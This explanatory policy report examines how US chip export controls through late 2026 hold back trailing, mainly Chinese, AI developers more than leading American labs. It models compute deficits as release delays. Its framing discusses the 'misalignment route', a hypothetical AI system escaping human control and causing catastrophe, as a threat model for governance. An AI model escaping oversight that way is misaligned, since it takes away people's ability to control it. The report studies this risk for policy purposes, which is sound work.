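# Chip controls hold back trailing AI developers more than leading ones: what this means for the risk of misaligned AI

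## What is a chip chokepoint, and why might it miss the leading AI developers?

AI systems learn from data by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips in large data centres. This computing power is usually called *compute*. A few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, make the chips and the machines that produce them. A *chokepoint* is a stage of this supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. Since October 2022, the United States has used several chokepoints at once to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the tools for making them, from Chinese buyers.

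Some supporters of these controls want to hold back a military and economic rival. Others fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and see chips as the one ingredient that governments can withhold. But the controls do not target the companies closest to the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are American or American-owned. If one of these companies is the most likely source of a catastrophe, stopping chip sales to China may do little to prevent it.

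### The supply chain of an AI chip

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors that AI data centres use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might use chips to govern AI, put Nvidia's share of that market above 90 per cent. Google and Amazon now design their own chips too. To make a chip, a factory projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, a step known as lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines can also print some advanced chips, but much less efficiently.

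ASML matters to AI mainly because of one customer, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, and Samsung held the rest.

A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, export rules bar ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading firm in this field, from buying EUV machines. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory on a common base, again depends mainly on TSMC. The finished chips go into data centres. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate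 the market for renting data-centre capacity, and most AI developers rent from one of the three or belong to one.

A country that wants to replace this chain has to replace all of it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, concludes that compute is now what holds Chinese AI back, because China lacks EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips and chip-design software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of the controls. Demand for AI has grown so fast that they are hard to enforce, smuggling is reportedly widespread, and buyers have allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. The two accounts are compatible, since China can lack these technologies and still obtain some restricted chips through smuggling.

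### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues cite four properties of compute to explain why a government worried about AI would control chips rather than data, algorithms or researchers.

Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, along with enough power and cooling to run them. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large when the study appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Satellites can find the buildings that house such clusters, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

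Compute is also *excludable*. A developer must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever physically holds the chip can shut others out. But once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

*Quantifiability* means that inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way.

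The last property is the *concentration* of supply. It makes the other three easier to exploit, because a government with only a few manufacturers to oversee has a good chance of learning where their output goes. New competitors face high barriers, and existing producers cannot expand quickly.

All four properties belong to the hardware, regardless of who owns it. A data centre in Texas is as easy to see and count as one in Inner Mongolia. Denying chips to some developers and supplying others is a political choice that the technology doesn't require.

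### Rules on who gets chips and rules on what owners do with them

A *supply-side control* is a rule on who may obtain chips or chipmaking tools. Export licences are the main example. A *use-side control* is a rule on what someone who already has chips may do with them, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run. Supply-side controls apply at the point of sale, so they don't limit what a buyer trains after delivery.

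The United States has done little to regulate how developers use chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required American developers to notify the government of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit the size of training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Use-side rules can apply while a company is building a system or after it has put the system to work. Sastry and colleagues argue that the later stage is too late for the worst risks, for two reasons. First, a copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Second, a dangerous model can do harm without any public release. A model that its developer uses only internally may even be more dangerous, since it could more easily reach private code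 and data, including its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. The second reason matters most here, because a rule on foreign buyers does not restrict a developer's internal use of its own model.

### Three routes to catastrophe, one lever

People fear several different kinds of catastrophe from AI. In *misuse*, a person or group uses a capable system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. In *interstate conflict*, competition over AI leads great powers to war. In *misalignment*, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. On what this report calls the *misalignment route*, such a system escapes human control and does catastrophic harm that nobody intended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates these three dangers and adds a fourth,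 the permanent entrenchment of a bad political order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a country that races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human: the country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or the AI could escape control.

The three routes depend on different things. Misuse becomes more likely as more people have a dangerous capability. The risk of war depends on how states interpret one another's intentions. Misalignment requires only one developer to build a sufficiently powerful system and fail to control it, even if that developer is law-abiding and well-meaning.

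Yet all three seem to require a great deal of compute, which is why chip control is appealing. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, growing by a factor of 350 million. If dangerous capabilities require even more compute, then the same tool, withholding chips, can keep a terrorist group from training its own system, slow a military rival and stop a reckless company. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They credit export controls on the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with helping to make catastrophes from such weapons rare. Barnett and Scher want an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They recommend it even to readers who doubt that misalignment is a serious risk, arguing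 that it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

Chip controls work best against the largest training runs, most of which belong to the leading developers. Some forms of misuse may need far less compute. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one model already appeared to exceed the biological threshold, while no publicly known model had reached the general one. Efficiency gains weaken chip controls further, because the same capability takes less compute to reach each year.

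### The asymmetry argument

In this report, *leading developers*, or leaders, are the few companies whose systems are at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Trailing developers* are the companies, state projects and small groups behind them. The argument that chip controls miss the misalignment route is as follows.

1. Chip controls, as governments now practise them, work by denying chips to named buyers, whether countries, companies or end users. This would be false if the rules also limited how much compute an approved buyer could own or what it could do with it.
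2. The leading developers are not among the buyers denied. Evidence that export rules or licences kept the leaders from chips they would otherwise have bought would refute this.
3. A catastrophically misaligned system is likeliest to come from a leading developer. The premise fails if trailing developers can build equally dangerous systems at about the same time, or if they take so much less care that their carelessness outweighs the leaders' head start.
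4. So these controls leave the misalignment route largely open.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction from several sources, of which Barnett and Scher come closest to making the whole argument. They rate four possible futures by how much of each danger they carry. A future in which governments barely intervene, much like the present, gets "High" for both loss of control and misuse. In a second future, the US government tightens export controls, takes charge of AI development at home and races ahead of its rivals. The misuse rating then falls to "Low", while loss of control stays at "High". These ratings show the asymmetry, but they are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and the second future combines chip controls with a government-led race, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the controls.

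A forum writer, alesziegler, reached a similar conclusion in a post on the partial lifting of US chip controls, arguing that the controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in the United States, or in a democracy, would turn out well, and less confident about a Chinese one. That claim is too strong, because a person who expects both to be dangerous could still support the controls if the Chinese system seemed somewhat worse, or if misuse were the main worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a state racing for a decisive military advantage might choose a quicker and more dangerous path to superintelligence, although the paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

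*Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that export controls fall far short because the leading companies are themselves trying to build superintelligence. It also reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both. Export law can therefore reach a leading developer, but in this case it restricted who could use finished models and did not affect Anthropic's supply of chips.

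The argument depends most on premise 3, which combines two claims. The first is about which developers reach new capabilities first. In the model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the developer with the largest compute budget reaches each new capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget follows once better methods have lowered the cost. The second claim is about how careful developers are, which the model doesn't cover. Some invented numbers show why both claims matter. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a catastrophic system and the trailing developers, independently, have a 2 per cent chance. The combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8 per cent, and a perfect chip embargo on the trailing group would reduce it only to 10 per cent. If the two figures were swapped, the same embargo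 would reduce the risk from 11.8 per cent to 2 per cent.

Defenders of the controls tend to judge risk by how many actors have advanced AI. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an online essay, argues that the spread of AI raises existential risk and that controls reduce the spread, though it concedes that people cannot agree on who should control the technology. This reasoning is sound for misuse, but for misalignment it depends on how much of the risk comes from developers who keep their chips and how much from those who lose them, as the arithmetic above shows.

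Restricting only American developers creates the reverse problem. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, objects in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* to a purely American ban on data centres because it would leave foreign companies such as Alibaba free to continue. A rule that binds only one side leaves the other side's systems as dangerous as before. Only a *common rule*, which limits every competing developer at once, avoids both problems.

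Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if denying chips to rivals does not change how the leaders behave. Many supporters of the controls reject this assumption, and expect a company with a longer lead to use some of that lead to work on safety.

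## Whom do today's chip controls hold back, and by how much?

The first two premises of the asymmetry argument are that export law works by denying chips to named buyers, and that the leading developers are not among those buyers. Reading the rules settles most of this. It is harder to establish how far the denied buyers fall behind, because nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, and because a developer short of chips can partly compensate in other ways.

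### American chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip export rules. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of the first broad package in October 2022, describes limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips, run supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. One test for a restricted chip was how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for Chinese customers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 790,000 of these chips, with sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, before BIS extended the rules to cover them.

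In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to a test of performance density, which is roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the same package extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. The stated purpose in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict China's ability to modernise its military. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that in December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that face special licence requirements, and placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory.

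In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to impose much broader controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the scheme to wartime rationing. A US-led group of countries would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while countries under arms embargoes would have had no access. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps on *total processing performance* (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

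The leading developers were in the unrestrained group because they were American or American-owned. The Diffusion Rule came close to restricting them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that it limited where the data-centre companies with the widest authorisation could place their AI computing power. But it did not restrict what they could train, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

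The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS implemented this in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the MI325X's TPP as 20,919, which only just qualifies, and that of Nvidia's newer B200 as about 36,000, far above the limit.

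Even this concession put American customers first. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American users, and production for China may not take factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. A chip shortage among leading developers would therefore be a reason to refuse a Chinese order.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

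All these rules dealt with chip sales and were much vaguer about renting. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade some of this renting, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

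The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, firms from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. (Its text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, and the rule treats Macau the same way. A firm counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so the rule also covers a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

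Several details make evasion harder. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre refuses to provide them, the rule presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The requirement also applies to chips delivered earlier if their owner later starts to serve customers from embargoed countries above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

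How strict the rule is in practice will depend on decisions BIS has yet to make. It will review applications case by case and has published no criteria. It has also exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the rule by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could remain unrestricted.

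A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporting advanced AI chips to these countries now requires a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter only has to file monthly reports. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries with such a licence requirement at about 45, up from about 40. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories abroad to treat Chinese-designed chips as uncontrolled, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

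This goes beyond a supply-side control in that it restricts what the owner of a data centre may do with chips it already has, but the restriction depends on who the customer is. An operator in Johor may train a model of any size for an American developer, and needs permission only when it gives Chinese customers more than a small cluster's worth of compute. Except for recommender systems, which are exempt, the rule applies regardless of what the chips are used to compute. BIS's examples of the dangers are weapons development, espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, which are all things a hostile government might do with AI, and they don't include loss of control over the AI itself.

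### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Nvidia's H100, a common unit for measuring AI compute, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, and the 12 million threshold divided by 15,832 is just under 758. A data centre can therefore offer Chinese customers up to 757 H100s before its suppliers need a licence. National Law Review calculates that for Nvidia's newer B300, the 223rd chip exceeds the threshold.

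By contrast, an American company's cluster of 200,000 H100s in Texas has an aggregate TPP of about 3.2 billion, some 260 times the threshold. The export rule does not apply because the chips have never left the country, and no other American rule caps the size of the cluster.

The difference matters most for training. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110, would take the cluster of 200,000 chips about two weeks and the 758 chips more than ten years. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The 758-chip threshold therefore rules out frontier training on rented chips without a licence. According to ChinaTalk, it is also low enough to catch large deployments of finished models.

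The rule governs exports, so as written it does not cover a Chinese firm that rents chips inside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese companies are exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities with no obvious ties to China.

### Who is restrained, and by what

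Firms in embargoed states face the tightest legal limits, and among these firms the effect falls almost entirely on Chinese developers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter controls, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the most advanced AI. The chip rules may matter for military purposes or misuse in Iran or Russia, but neither country has a developer that seems likely to build the world's most capable system.

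Buyers in the licensed countries face milder limits. They may have to wait for a licence and explain who their customers are, but BIS does not presume that it will refuse them. For most sales to the United Arab Emirates, it presumes approval, according to Legal 500. The five countries added in November, including Brazil, are on the list because chips might be sent on from them to China, not because they are expected to develop dangerous AI systems. Because the exemption depends on a company's nationality, a Malaysian company needs a licence for the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, while an American company building an identical one next door does not.

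The main restraint on small actors (start-ups, university groups, criminals, terrorists) is price. Export law hardly affects those outside the countries under embargo or licence requirements. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and that the largest American training runs at the time of its paper used about 100,000. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, three months would cost about $108 million for 25,000 chips and $432 million for 100,000. Hardly any small group can pay that, so no licence rule is needed to stop them. A licence rule also wouldn't help much once a developer has published a model's weights.

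The leading developers are not in any of these groups, so premises 1 and 2 hold as far as the law is concerned, though a company can also be short of chips for other reasons, such as a lack of factory capacity. The November rule may help the leaders slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of surplus computing capacity in Asia since the rule took effect, and the rule does not prevent American developers from renting it.

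### How large is China's compute deficit?

CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. China's total consists of about 2.7 million chips that American companies had adapted for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips. The ratio is about three to one, but it doesn't account for the chips in the United States being faster on average. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares total computing capacity and puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one. The two estimates would agree if the average chip in the United States had a little over three times the computing capacity of the average chip in China.

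Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those ratios, 25 to one and then 50 to one, compare each year's output from two companies, not the total computing power of the two countries. China still owns the Nvidia chips it bought earlier, and American developers also use chips from Google and Amazon. Anthropic also cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much computing power as China if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from such a policy, which is a reason to treat its figures with caution, but this one is close to RAND's. The Huawei figures are more useful for judging how the gap will change. If they are right and China cannot import chips, its deficit will grow.

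Counting processors may also overstate China's computing power, since training depends on moving data between chips quickly. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that Huawei's newer system for linking its chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and that mainstream AI software supports it less well. It also finds that Chinese hardware is catching up.

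Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make every one of these estimates uncertain, and CSIS left both out of its count.

CSIS has a more basic objection to national totals, which is that a country does not train a model with all its chips at once. On this view, China's position at the frontier depends on whether it can gather enough compute in one laboratory, and 100,000 chips would be only about 2 per cent of the Chinese stock in CSIS's projection. CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time and might keep pace as these grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. It expects concentrating chips in this way to fail only later in the decade, when a single frontier model may take millions of chips.

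The objection is right about single training runs, but a laboratory also needs compute for many experiments before the final run and for serving customers afterwards. Anthropic stresses the experiments because developers use them to discover more efficient methods. A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 chips for one large run could still be well behind an American rival that has the same number for training and another 100,000 for research. Concentrating compute in one Chinese developer would also mean taking it from others, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which both train their own models and sell services. A government can order this, but it would harm the rest of its industry. The relevant gap is therefore between the best-supplied Chinese laboratory and its American rivals, and it is probably smaller than tenfold but larger than the size of a single cluster suggests.

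### From a deficit to a delay

For the misalignment route, the important quantity is the *lead*, the time by which a trailing developer reaches a given capability after the leader. A simple model converts a compute deficit into a lead. Let *effective compute* be physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, so that a method that halves the compute needed for a result doubles effective compute. Suppose that the leader always has *k* times as much effective compute as the trailing developer, and that for both it grows by a factor *g* every year. When the leader reaches some level *C*, the trailing developer has *C*/*k*. After *t* years it has (*C*/*k*) × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, which equals *C* when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*. The delay is therefore

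*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

The growth rate is the least certain input. Training compute has historically doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If methods also become nearly four times as efficient each year, which is an assumption and not a measurement, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A tenfold deficit then means a lag of ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. The next table shows how much the lag depends on the deficit and the growth rate.

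| Compute deficit *k* | Basis | Delay if *g* = 15 | Delay if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CSIS, all chips counted as equal | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10 | RAND, total capacity | 10 months | 20 months |
| 11 | Anthropic, if controls tighten | 11 months | 21 months |
| 25 | Huawei's output in 2026 against Nvidia's | 14 months | 28 months |

Large differences in hardware produce modest differences in time, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the hardware deficit. If effective compute grows fifteenfold per year, doubling the deficit from tenfold to twentyfold adds only three months. Faster growth shortens the delay. If AI systems sped up AI research so much that effective compute grew a hundredfold per year, a tenfold deficit would cause a delay of six months, although much more would happen in those six months than in six months today.

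Anthropic instead argues that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in methods, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and its own models increasingly help to run them. If so, *k* in the formula would rise over time instead of staying constant. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the United States closes the remaining loopholes. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 12-month lead requires a fifteenfold deficit in effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold deficit (15 × 15). The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore requires either much slower growth or very strong compounding, for which the paper gives an argument but no measurement.

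ChinaTalk estimates how long the November rule would delay China's AI compute. In its model, chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its frontier compute, meaning compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. For every ten percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative and says the largest unknown is how far the rule will reach in practice.

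This delay is longer than the formula above would suggest. Losing a third of one's compute multiplies the deficit by 1.5, which at fifteenfold growth means a delay of less than two months. The estimates differ mainly because ChinaTalk tracks only hardware. The stock of physical chips grows more slowly than effective compute, so replacing lost chips takes longer than making up for them with better methods. ChinaTalk therefore expects the gap between models to be narrower than the gap in compute.

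Under either calculation, the controls only delay a Chinese system. The trailing developer reaches the same capability some months later, and its system may be just as hard to control. The earlier example of a perfect embargo was too favourable to the controls because it removed the trailing group's risk altogether. The delay reduces the danger from trailing developers only if something happens in the meantime that makes the later system safer or stops it.

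### Why the measured lag is shorter

Comparisons of actual models mostly show a gap smaller than ten months. Tom's Hardware reports two such estimates. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI later put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which expresses doubt that denying compute can preserve a lead in models, puts the gap at only two to three months. Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months".

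The formula can also be used to estimate a compute deficit from a lag. With fifteenfold growth, a lag of three months corresponds to a deficit of about two to one in effective compute, and a lag of six months to about four to one. If RAND is right that the national deficit is tenfold, the best Chinese models are better than their country's share of compute would predict. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for policy.

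One explanation is the concentration that CSIS describes, since the best Chinese laboratory may have far more than a tenth of the compute its American rivals use. Another is that a trailing developer needs less compute, because it knows which approaches have worked and can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also use *distillation*, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. To the extent that Anthropic is right, part of the Chinese position depends on American compute that no chip rule covers, and that position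 would weaken if the leading developers protected their models better.

The measurements are also limited to released models. A leading developer may have a stronger model that it has not released, or has given only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Unreleased models also add to the risk of misalignment, so the lead that matters may be longer than the public one. Anthropic notes that some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, so a measure of open-weight models may miss the strongest Chinese systems and exaggerate the lag. The measured gap also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recently changed the tests behind its index, Chinese models fell slightly further behind.

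None of these lags measures the effect of the controls, because that would require knowing how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. Asia Society emphasizes that the gap, once 12 to 14 months, shrank while the United States was tightening its rules. This is good evidence that the controls did not stop China from narrowing the gap, but they may still have slowed its progress. Without them, China might have caught up completely. Anthropic believes that it would have, and attributes the narrow gap to distillation and to chips obtained through loopholes. The lags are consistent with both this explanation and the view that the controls did nothing.

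The November rule offers a better test because it removes a source of compute that only some Chinese developers depend on. Moonshot is among the most exposed, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship might then appear around the middle of 2027, about six months late, but this estimate covers one developer and relies on one anonymous source. Z.ai is also late with its next flagship, but another source attributed part of that delay to American safeguards against distillation, which were in place before the rule.

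Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, expects the effect to vary between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while others train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. If Moonshot's releases slow in 2027 and DeepSeek's do not, that difference will be better evidence of the effect of chip denial than any comparison of national totals.

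## Are the leading developers really fully supplied?

Export law allows the leading developers to buy the best chips on the market, but they may not get as many as they want. In 2026 they spent record sums on compute and still ran short. If a shortage holds them back, the asymmetry argument needs a correction, because its second premise leaves out that limit.

### Record spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend more on AI data centres than any other companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84 per cent in a year. For all of 2026, they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same range. In January they had planned to spend about $640 billion. These sums cover buildings and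 power equipment as well as chips.

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement an American company files before first selling shares to the public, is the most detailed account of what one laboratory buys. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the compute deals named in the October 2026 filing and gets between $782 billion and $807 billion, spread over the years to 2036. The largest deals are for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a broader figure of $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, most of them for compute, with about half due by the end of 2030. Spread over four years, that half is about $110 billion a year, five times Anthropic's rate of spending on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

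Under one of these contracts, Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which also develops its own models, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity arrives, probably in December 2026. At the rent of two dollars per chip per hour assumed earlier, that would pay for about 2.1 million chips running around the clock. Newer chips cost more to rent, but even at five dollars the number is about 850,000. By comparison, a data centre abroad can offer Chinese customers only 757 H100s before its suppliers need a licence. The number of SpaceXAI chips in one connected cluster determines how large a single training run can be, but it can't be worked out from the price.

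Suppliers also help the laboratories pay for computing. The chipmaker AMD has committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supplying computing capacity worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying a Fortune report, lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google, $15 billion from Amazon and $42 billion from Broadcom, which leases TPU equipment to Anthropic. A chipmaker that owns part of a laboratory benefits from keeping it supplied through both the sales and the laboratory's growth.

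Anthropic isn't short of cash either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports from the filing that the company held $112.4 billion at the end of June 2026, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

### What the money could not buy

Yet the same filing, which Tom's Hardware quotes, describes Anthropic as working in "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company about to sell shares has an interest in telling investors that customers want more than it can deliver. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given customers the same explanation in May 2026. According to GMT8 Press, he told a developer conference that the company had difficulties with compute because it had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold.

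Such a mistake takes a long time to correct, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The compute it had in early 2026 was based on the needs it predicted when it placed orders between mid-2024 and early 2025. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab in this position can limit usage, delay new customers or look elsewhere for compute, which is scarcer and may be more expensive.

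A developer can also end up with too much compute. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for idle computers if they arrive and there aren't enough customers to use them. Its revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its rivals. Compute may therefore have limited Anthropic more in the spring than in the autumn.

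Physical bottlenecks make shortages harder to end. A working AI chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and space in a data center with power, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be put to use. Suppose factories could make enough processors for ten million chips, packaging for nine million and memory for eight million. The world would get eight million chips, and adding packaging capacity would not raise that number.

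In April 2026, 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a Chinese-language report on the large technology companies' results, said that a shortage of memory chips was raising the cost of AI hardware. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported at about the same time that Meta had raised its spending plan partly because components cost more. Some of the record spending therefore paid for higher prices, and the number of chips grew less than the budgets did. Nvidia and the companies that design their own chips also compete for much of the same packaging capacity at TSMC.

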